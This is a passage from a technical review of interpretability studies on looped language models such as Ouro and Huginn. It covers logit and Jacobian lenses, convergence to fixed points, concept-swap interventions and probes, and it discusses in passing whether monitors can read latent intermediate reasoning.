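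That argument is largely right for these models, but it also requires the output layers to have learned to handle states from different loops. Ouro learns this from the loss after each of its four loops, while Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae learn it because the number of loops varies during training. Sesodia and colleagues' models were trained with neither, which may be why the logit lens was so unreliable on them. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran Ouro for six loops, two more than it had trained with, so the readings from the last two loops have less justification.

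For every token in a generated answer, they found the first loop after which the top-ranked token stayed the same. In the table, I count a token as settled from that loop on. The table leaves out the Ouro-Thinking versions.

| Model | Layers in the loop (outside it) | Loops run | Settled at first loop: GSM8K | Settled at first loop: simple arithmetic | Loop by which 90% had settled: GSM8K / arithmetic |
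|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 (0) | 6 | 85% | 82% | 2 / 3 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 (0) | 6 | 90% | 92% | 2 / 1 |
| Parcae | 8 (16) | 8 | 88% | 87% | 2 / 2 |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 (8) | 16 | 87% | 93% | 2 / 1 |
| LoopUS | 25 (3) | 20 | 36% | 29% | 2 / 2 |
| Huginn | 4 (4) | 16 | 29% | 28% | 9 / 11 |

In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76 to 89% of answer tokens settled at the first loop, averaged over four sets of prompts. LoopUS usually needed a second loop. Only Huginn's answer tokens settled gradually, a third at the first loop and 90% by the eighth to eleventh, depending on the prompts.

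Huginn takes more loops than Ouro to reach a decision, but its loops are much shorter. A state decoded after Huginn's ninth loop has passed through 2 + 4 × 9 + 2 = 40 layers, while a state in Ouro-2.6B passes through 48 in the first loop alone. Measured in layers, Huginn isn't obviously slower than Ouro, so its higher loop count isn't clear evidence that it deliberates more. Loop length doesn't explain why Rec-OLMo needs only 14 layers for its first prediction, but that model was converted from a finished one whose layers could already predict text without looping.

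Ouro's loops are also long enough that a reading at the end of one could miss intermediate results. Ouro could compute 24 and subtract 5 within its first loop, as an ordinary transformer could in a single pass, and a reading at the end of that loop would then show only 19.

The high averages also don't mean that these models finish their reasoning in one loop. The models wrote their answers as ordinary text, in which most tokens are easy to predict. In "She has 19 pens left", only the number requires calculation. If 85% of tokens settle at the first loop, the other 15% could include every token that depends on a calculation. Tracking only the tokens that state a result would test this.

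One of their attention measurements suggests that later loops can perform important computation. They gave the models short passages that stated the answer to a question, followed by the question. In the first loop of Ouro-1.4B, attention from the prompt's last token to the stated answer was about an eighth of what an even spread would give. By the last loop, it was about twice the even share. The measurement covers only the last layer of the loop, but the model seems to use the answer at the last token mainly after the first loop.

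Harder problems generally did not make the top-ranked token change more often across loops. In every model, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the number rose from 1.3 changes per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers. This fits the idea that Huginn uses its loops at least a little for calculation. The MATH results are less informative, because a model that writes out its solution can handle a harder problem by writing more tokens, without doing more computation on each.

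They also checked whether attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, change function between loops. They described each head in the loop's last layer by eight statistics, such as how much attention it gives to the previous token and how far back it looks. Then they divided the distance a head's statistics moved between loops by the typical distance between different heads. This ratio ranged from 0.02 for Rec-OLMo to 0.44 for Ouro-1.4B, and about half of Ouro-1.4B's movement was a shift common to all its heads. In every model, heads kept their identity across loops more consistently than expected by chance.

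Researchers who identify what a head does in one loop can therefore expect it to behave similarly in the next. But the attention statistics describe only where a head attends, not what it transfers. A head that always attends to the previous token could transfer the number 24 in one loop and 19 in another.

### Agreement and correctness

Settling means that a loop's top-ranked token matches the model's final choice, even if that choice is wrong. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, distinguished settling from correctness in Huginn. They compared the model's preferred answer after four loops with its answer after 32 on 128 questions from MMLU and 128 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

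| Change from loop 4 to loop 32 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 24 | 23 |
| Right to wrong | 7 | 27 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 30 | 51 |
| Right at both loops | 20 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer at both loops | 47 | 23 |

On MMLU, the extra loops raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, but the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its final accuracy of 21% was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Corrections like the one von Busch observed do occur, but we can't assume that a sequence of changing answers shows reasoning that is getting closer to the correct answer. After loop 16, the answers changed much less often and accuracy barely changed. A monitor could therefore have used a stable answer to predict Huginn's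 final answer, but not to determine with much confidence whether it was correct.

How researchers score the answers also matters. Luo and Yu tested Huginn on 32 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, in two formats. In the first, they listed the options and compared the probabilities of their labels. In the second, they omitted the list and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The answers at three sampled intermediate loops differed from the final answer in about 35% of cases in the first format and about 7% in the second. The two formats produced the same final answer for only 10 of the ARC-Challenge questions and 12 of the MMLU questions, while independent random choices would agree on about eight in each set. The prompts also differed, so scoring alone may not explain the gap. Still, with so little agreement, conclusions about when Huginn "decides" depend partly on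 the test format.

Even on ordinary text, later loops don't always predict better. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how often each loop correctly predicted the next token of a given prompt. On mathematics prompts, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% at the first loop to 62.0% and never declined. The base versions of Ouro were most accurate at the third or fourth loop, while the Thinking versions were most accurate at the first or second on most prompt sets.

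### What a loss after every loop makes readable

Ouro's loss after every loop should make its loop ends readable, but Huginn's loop ends are readable through its coda without such a loss. A loss after every loop also seems unnecessary for early decisions. Parcae and Rec-OLMo settle as early as Ouro, and they learned to exit at different depths by training with a random number of loops instead.

Ouro's loss may also make intermediate steps harder to see, because it trains every loop to predict "19" just before the answer to the problem about the pens. If the first loop gave "24" a probability of 0.9, "19" could have at most 0.1, so that loop's loss would be at least −log 0.1, or about 2.3. The model can reduce the effect of this loss by making an exit at the first loop less likely, but the entropy term in its objective discourages this. Training therefore favours guessing the final answer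 early over making the intermediate one easy to read.

The model can satisfy this loss and still keep the 24. Suppose the toy model from earlier had a third dimension, and the output matrix contained only zeros for it. The model could store the intermediate result there while the first two dimensions predicted the answer. The next loop could use the stored value, and a linear probe could find it, but the logit lens would return the same scores whatever the third dimension contained. A real output matrix probably ignores few directions completely, but the model could also store the result in a direction that changes the scores only slightly.

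Liang and colleagues' models did not face this conflict at most positions because their loss applied only to the final answer, so training did not push the states at the relation positions towards some other word. In text pretraining, the model must predict the next token at almost every position, including those where it might store an intermediate result. The logit lens's success on Liang and colleagues' models may therefore not carry over to Ouro or Huginn, even though neither kind of model learned from step-by-step labels on these tasks.

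Training every loop on the same target also affects how we should interpret agreement between loops. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's reasoning traces are more aligned with its final outputs than an explicit chain of thought is, but the training loss rewards this agreement. Successive readings of "19" could come from a model that computed 24 as an intermediate step, or from one that produced 19 in the first loop and then raised its probability.

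Some information in looped models keeps a stable form across loops, even though it is not a prediction of the next word. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that use the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model has stated any answer, to predict whether its answer will be correct. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth without measurable loss. Researchers could also use similar probes to look for intermediate results, but they would need to know which values to look for.

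Sesodia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effect of extra losses, which they added to a 32-layer transformer without loops. With a loss on the last layer only and a low learning rate, the model usually solved the task, but nearly all the nodes became decodable only in about the last eight layers. At a higher learning rate, it failed in all five training runs. When they added a next-token loss after layers 8, 16 and 24, it succeeded in two of the five, and the nodes then became decodable one after another from layer 10 or 16 onwards.

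The added losses never used an intermediate node as the target for a longer question, so predicting the next token at several depths doesn't necessarily remove the intermediate steps from the hidden states. It may even encourage a model to start those steps earlier. But only two runs succeeded, and they used a different learning rate from the model without the extra losses. Sesodia and colleagues found the intermediate nodes with linear probes, so the logit lens might not have shown them.

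## Jacobian lenses and state dynamics in looped models

The Jacobian lens carries a hidden state forward using an averaged derivative. In ordinary models, it recovered more intermediate concepts than the other lenses. Wang and Reid adapted it to Ouro-2.6B, run with four loops, and Huginn, run with 16. They compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

### Fitting a lens to an unrolled loop

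A Jacobian lens has one matrix per layer, but a looped model uses each layer several times. Wang and Reid treat every application of a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro's 48 layers count as 192 and Huginn's eight count as 68 (2 + 4 × 16 + 2).

1. Run the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens and store the state after every unrolled layer. Standard recording tools keep only the state from a layer's last application, so this step needs a special adapter.
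2. Choose a target, such as the final state or the state at the end of the second loop.
3. For each earlier layer, compute how the target would change if the state at that layer changed slightly. The calculation runs through all the loops in between.
4. Average these derivatives over passages and positions, which gives one matrix for each unrolled layer.

Some mistakes in this procedure produce no error message. With the wrong setting, Huginn's code runs all its loops without tracking gradients, so every derivative is zero. Huginn also starts from random noise, so researchers have to hold that noise constant to avoid averaging over different computations.

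### Ouro needs one lens per loop

A lens aimed at Ouro's final state returned only punctuation for the first three loops, whereas separate lenses aimed at each loop's end worked from the second loop on. The punctuation came from the choice of target, not from a lack of content in the loops. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the separate lenses showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop. In the second they showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remained readable in the third and fourth.

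Distance alone doesn't explain the failure. In all three models, the averaged derivative weakens over tens of layers. In Qwen, a lens aimed 39 layers ahead predicted the model's final top token only 2% of the time, but it still carried "Italy" to its target. Between the middle layers of Ouro's second and third loops, the averaged derivative reproduced the overall state better than it had in Qwen, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 compared with 0.19. But it didn't carry "Italy" across, although the separate lenses showed "Italy" on both sides of the boundary.

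Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training loss after every loop, which makes the loop-end states decodable. By the third loop, the top token matches the final one 92% of the time. The next loop then has to convert the state back into a form its middle layers can use. This conversion is nonlinear, so one averaged matrix can't reproduce it for all prompts.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) provides independent evidence for the conversion. It uses the logit lens to answer multiple-choice questions from every layer of Ouro-1.4B. In the later loops, accuracy fell over the first layers and rose again towards the end, so the state seems to leave the decodable form and return to it in each loop. However, the claim that the conversion stops a lens from carrying concepts across the boundary depends heavily on the single riddle about Italy.

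*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that probes for answer correctness transfer between Ouro's loops. This is still compatible with this account if each loop recreates the same content in the same directions without passing it on in that form. Wang and Reid's lenses fit this explanation. Matrices for the same layer in different loops, each aimed at its own loop's end, had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for mismatched layers.

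Arithmetic was harder to interpret. For 47 + 38, the answer became stable in Ouro's middle layers only in the fourth loop, but the loop-end state showed "eighty" from the second loop onward. Wang and Reid call this a partial answer. "Eighty" could equally be the first word of "eighty-five", in which case the model may already have had the whole answer.

### Huginn's window of two loops

In Huginn, each lens works only for the last one or two loops before its target. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the end of loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 3 and 4. A lens aimed at the end of loop 8 ranked it first in loop 8, one aimed at the end of loop 12 in loops 11 and 12, and one aimed at the final state in the last two loops. The answer was therefore readable from about loop 3 to the end, but no single lens could show this.

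Uneven spacing between targets can also create a false trend. With only four targets, the number of readable concepts appeared to grow from loop to loop, as if Huginn were gradually accumulating results. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every loop, the count stayed roughly level after the first few loops.

"Tokyo" might persist because the state stores it, or because Huginn recomputes it from the text, which it receives again in every loop. Wang and Reid tested this by removing the text input after eight loops. Until then, the answer's median rank over their prompts was 11. One loop later it was 2,749, and it soon reached around 40,000, which is chance level. This is limited evidence for recomputation, because the block had never received an empty input in training, and the unfamiliar input could also have destroyed a stored answer.

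The second test avoids this problem by replacing the text input with that of a prompt that differs by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when only the last four loops received the new input. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four. Huginn's state therefore follows its current input and retains little from earlier loops, so a "Tokyo" that is readable in 14 successive loops is not evidence of 14 steps of reasoning.

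### Which looped models settle

Blayney and colleagues studied the same persistence without a lens. They ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems with their solutions and measured how far each state was from its value after the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama-3.2-1B quickly approached a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. Ouro-1.4B did not; its changes from one loop to the next became small but kept adding up.

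If the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer in it does too. Suppose three layers turn state a into b, b into c, and c back into a. The second layer then receives b and returns c in every loop. The states a, b and c can be quite different, so a converged model repeats the same cycle of states rather than staying in one state. Blayney and colleagues also prove that attention patterns must converge as the states do.

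Exceptions seem to be rare. Geiping and colleagues observed that some of Huginn's states circle or drift indefinitely, but Blayney and colleagues found this for only about 0.02% of tokens when the model had no system prompt. That share depends on thresholds they chose by eye.

They attribute convergence partly to architecture. In randomly initialised models, feeding in the text at every loop produced stable states with most types of normalisation, and no design was stable without this repeated input. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with it. Training also affects convergence. Huang and colleagues trained models with a fixed five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% when the gradient had passed through all five loops in training, but by at most 2% when it had passed through only the last two. Huginn was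 also trained with a truncated gradient, so its convergence can't be attributed to the text input alone.

Earlier research divides the layers of ordinary transformers into three stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build general representations, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues compared each loop with an ordinary model by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention and correlating the resulting profiles across depth. The table gives averages over the loops they tested.

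| Model | Receives the text in every loop? | Reaches a fixed point? | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae (770 million parameters) | Yes | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | No | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Yes | Yes | −0.24 |

The converted Llama uses its prelude and coda for the first and last stages and repeats the middle stages in its loop. Ouro goes through all the stages in every loop. Ouro-2.6B goes through them twice per loop, probably because its developers made it by duplicating the smaller model's layers. An interpretability method designed for ordinary models may therefore work within a single loop of these models, even if it fails across several loops.

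Huginn is the exception, and Blayney and colleagues suggest this is because its frequent normalisation prevents the very large activations that drive these stages in other models. When they removed such activations from the converted Llama, its profile also stopped resembling an ordinary model's. Huginn is the looped model in which researchers have looked hardest for a latent chain of thought, but because it is unusual, failing to find one there is weak evidence about looped models in general.

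Convergence also raises doubts about treating successive loops as successive steps. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) replaces a set number of loops with a numerical solver that searches for the fixed point directly. During training, the model's first guess moved so close to the fixed point that the solver could be removed at inference with little loss in performance. The solver's intermediate states depend on the search method, and they needn't correspond to steps in the calculation, such as 24 and then 19 in the problem about the pens.

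### How convergence can defeat a derivative

A model with a single number as its state can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose each loop computes

sᵢ = 0.3 sᵢ₋₁ + 0.7 e

where e is the input that the model receives in every loop. If e is 24, the state also approaches 24, whatever its starting value, and then stays there. Now suppose a researcher adds 1 to the state. After one more loop, 0.3 of the disturbance remains, after two loops 0.09, and after eight loops about 0.00007. The state contains 24 the whole time, yet the derivative of the final state with respect to the earlier one is almost zero. A lens based on that derivative measures what a change to the old state would do, and here the input overrides the change.

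A real state has thousands of dimensions that shrink at different rates, which can distort the lens's output. Uniform shrinkage alone would not do this, because the lens normalises the result before applying the output matrix. Suppose the direction for "Tokyo" shrinks to 0.3 of its size in each loop and an unrelated direction shrinks to 0.6. If they start equal, the unrelated one is four times as large after two loops and 256 times as large after eight. The lens would then return a word associated with the unrelated direction.

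These rates are illustrative and were not measured on Huginn. Blayney and colleagues calculated a figure of 0.24 for Huginn, but it covers only the part of the update that multiplies the previous state by a fixed matrix, and they caution that the analysis doesn't strictly apply because Huginn normalises its states. Wang and Reid found that Huginn's averaged derivative fell below 0.06 on their scale within four or five loops. If it started near 1, it roughly halved in each loop. The derivative with respect to the prelude's output, by contrast, did not fall with distance, which is what we would expect if the input kept regenerating the content.

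Huang and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why developers can backpropagate through only the last few loops. Near a stable fixed point, the effect of earlier loops on the training gradient decays geometrically.

Wang and Reid instead argue that over long distances the derivative points in different directions for different prompts, so the derivatives cancel out when averaged. In the illustration, the derivative is small for every prompt. Both effects could be present in Huginn. To separate them, researchers would have to compare the size of the long-distance average with the size of the derivative for single prompts. If the single-prompt derivatives were large, cancellation would be the cause, and a lens fitted to similar prompts might work better. If they were small too, no choice of prompts would help.

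Convergence is a poor explanation for Ouro because its states don't reach a fixed point. The conversion at the loop boundary fits the evidence better. Using a nearby target helps in both models, since it avoids the boundary in Ouro and the shrinkage in Huginn.

### Different fixed points within the block

Separate fixed points might also explain why a lens works on some layers of Huginn's block and not others. On Lu and colleagues' arithmetic prompts, the logit lens worked on the first three layers but not the fourth. If each layer settles at its own fixed point, each may need its own correction, as in the tuned lens.

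Neither Blayney and colleagues nor Wang and Reid test this inference, and it is also incomplete. Convergence isn't needed to explain why a lens reads some layers better than others, because the layers of an ordinary transformer also differ in this way without any fixed points. Convergence would explain why the same difference recurs in every loop, and Wang and Reid's lenses are consistent with that. Two Huginn lenses with targets four loops apart were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when compared at the same distance from their targets. When the comparison was off by one loop, the similarity dropped to 0.43.

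The pattern may not be general either. On ordinary chat prompts, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens gave Huginn's next token the highest probability after the last layer of the block, where Lu and colleagues had found the lens's output least readable. But the two studies used different prompts, and Wang and Reid scored the next token of a text while Lu and colleagues looked for digits. A direct test would fit a correction for one layer in a late loop, then apply it to the same layer in other loops and to the other layers in the same loop.

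### Swapping and removing concepts

Wang and Reid also repeated Gurnee and colleagues' intervention experiments, including those that swapped the lens directions of two concepts. In the removal tests, they deleted lens directions and counted how many correct answers stayed correct.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions answered correctly, no intervention | 57 of 90 | 43 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
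| Two-hop questions: swap changes the answer as predicted | 47 of 90 | 26 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Facts about a concept: swap changes the answer as predicted | 80 of 192 | 73 of 192 | 25 of 192 |
| Model reports a swapped concept among its top five words | 69% | 106 of 133 | 124 of 126 |
| Correct answers kept after removing the concept's direction | 26 of 36 | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| Correct answers kept after removing the ten strongest directions | 23 of 36 | 0 of 42 | 1 of 28 |
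| Correct answers kept after removing ten random word directions | 35 of 36 | 37 of 42 | 26 of 28 |

Only the two-hop test clearly requires multi-step reasoning, since the model has to find an unstated concept and then use it. Wang and Reid say the test on facts also involves an intermediate concept, but a question about the capital of France, for example, may need only one recalled fact. The reporting test concerns a single concept that the model was about to name anyway. Of the three models, Huginn did best on the reporting test and worst on two-hop questions, so being able to steer its next word easily doesn't mean we can find its intermediate steps.

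Ouro's 26 successes are still the best evidence that this kind of decoding can work on a looped model that learned latent reasoning in pretraining. Each success required a specific new answer, which Ouro would rarely produce if the intervention had only damaged its state. Ouro answered only 43 of the questions correctly without intervention, so 26 is also fairly high. But Wang and Reid don't report the check that Gurnee and colleagues used to rule out the possibility that a direction for the bridge entity already contains part of the answer. They also don't break down the two-hop results by loop, so we can't tell whether Ouro completes both hops within one loop.

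Huginn's five successes are hard to interpret because the model answered only 25 of the questions correctly to begin with. As with Lu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the result may reflect the model's limited ability more than a failure of the lens.

In the test on facts, swapping the concept in all of Ouro's second, third and fourth loops changed the answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21%, 29% and 25% for swaps in the second, third or fourth loop alone. After a failed swap in the second loop alone, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop and 44th at the end of the fourth, while the original returned to first place. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original concept from the context. When a swap in the fourth loop alone failed, it was because the original answer was already too well established.

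In Huginn, swapping the concept during only the last part of the loop sequence worked exactly as often as swapping it during three parts. Swapping it during only the second-to-last part worked in 3% of trials. A looped model may therefore use a concept even if an intervention at one loop fails. Researchers need to choose loops where the lens is valid and continue the intervention long enough to keep the model from recovering.

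The number of directions removed also matters. Removing one concept's direction from Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing the ten strongest directions left only six, so the first result alone doesn't show that the loop contributes nothing. The control with random words doesn't fully establish that losing those concepts caused the errors, because ten random directions probably contain much less of the state than the ten strongest ones. A better control would remove an equally large part of the state.

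The test on facts swapped countries, months, animals and numbers. In both looped models, all 48 number trials failed under every condition, while the country swaps worked in 33 of 48 trials in Ouro. The method thus fails on the kind of value that an arithmetic problem requires. We can't predict from the success with countries whether the lens would find 24 in the problem about the pens, or whether changing it would alter the answer.

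Wang and Reid also ran the tests on the fine-tuned version, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Swaps changed 22 of 90 two-hop answers and 35% of the answers about facts, slightly fewer than in the base model. The fine-tuned model was also slightly less accurate without intervention. More training on written reasoning therefore didn't make the lens directions more effective. The two versions have the same architecture, but neither learned to replace written steps with latent ones, so the comparison doesn't test the kind of training that Coconut and CODI use.

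### Probes, patches and sparse features

The Jacobian lens is also limited to showing what tends to influence the target, which affects every negative result. If a model holds a number for later use, the lens may return nothing, and Wang and Reid point out that it can't distinguish idle content from absent content. Linear probes don't have this problem, but a probe can detect a number that the model never uses.

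That seems to happen in Ouro. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), a study of how later loops redirect two-hop retrieval in the Ouro models, cites an experiment by Shalev Merin (2026) on two-step arithmetic in Ouro-1.4B. A probe could read the intermediate result, but the model did not use it. In the pens example, a probe would find 24 in the hidden state, but the model would reach 19 in some other way. A monitor that relied on the probe alone would describe the wrong calculation.

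Longer chains have given more positive results. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes patching experiments on ten-hop chains in a model that applies a four-layer block six times. At loops 2 to 4, the researchers replaced the representation of an intermediate entity with one from another chain. After one more loop, probes found the entities that should follow in that other chain. A single pass through the four layers can therefore advance the chain by several hops, so the number of loops need not match the number of hops.

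Patches made at any of the first four loops almost never changed the predicted endpoint until the fifth loop, when the model gave the new chain's endpoint in 77.3 to 97.9% of cases. Looking only for changes in the output would therefore have missed the patches' effects for several loops. At loops 2 to 5, the patches outperformed random ones of the same size by 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points. At the first loop, random patches scored 51%, so success there is much weaker evidence about the entity's representation. The causal evidence comes from one trained model, because the three repetitions varied the test chains, not the weights.

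These results and Sesodia and colleagues' experiments on closed chains of nodes show that looped transformers can take intermediate steps that researchers can find with probes and change by patching. Neither study shows that Huginn or Ouro solves text problems in the same way. A comparable experiment on Ouro would replace the first result in a two-step calculation with a different value, keep that value in place through the remaining loops, and check whether Ouro gives the answer it implies.

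Sparse autoencoders could help with steps that don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published one trained on a looped language model. The closest substitute is Wang and Reid's concept inventory, which approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few lens directions with positive weights. With 50 directions, it accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can only use directions that correspond to words, so it can't identify what makes up the remaining variance.

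The inventory did distinguish a right answer from a wrong one in a longer version of the currency riddle, which asked about the time before 2002. Ouro correctly answered that Italy used the lira. "Italy" appeared in 177 combinations of layer and position in the first loop and 390 in the last, while "euro" fell from 259 in the second loop to 188. Huginn answered "the Euro", and words for Italy or its old currency appeared in only five places across the entire network. The step missing from Huginn's states was probably missing from its reasoning too, because we would expect a model that never identified the country to give this wrong answer.
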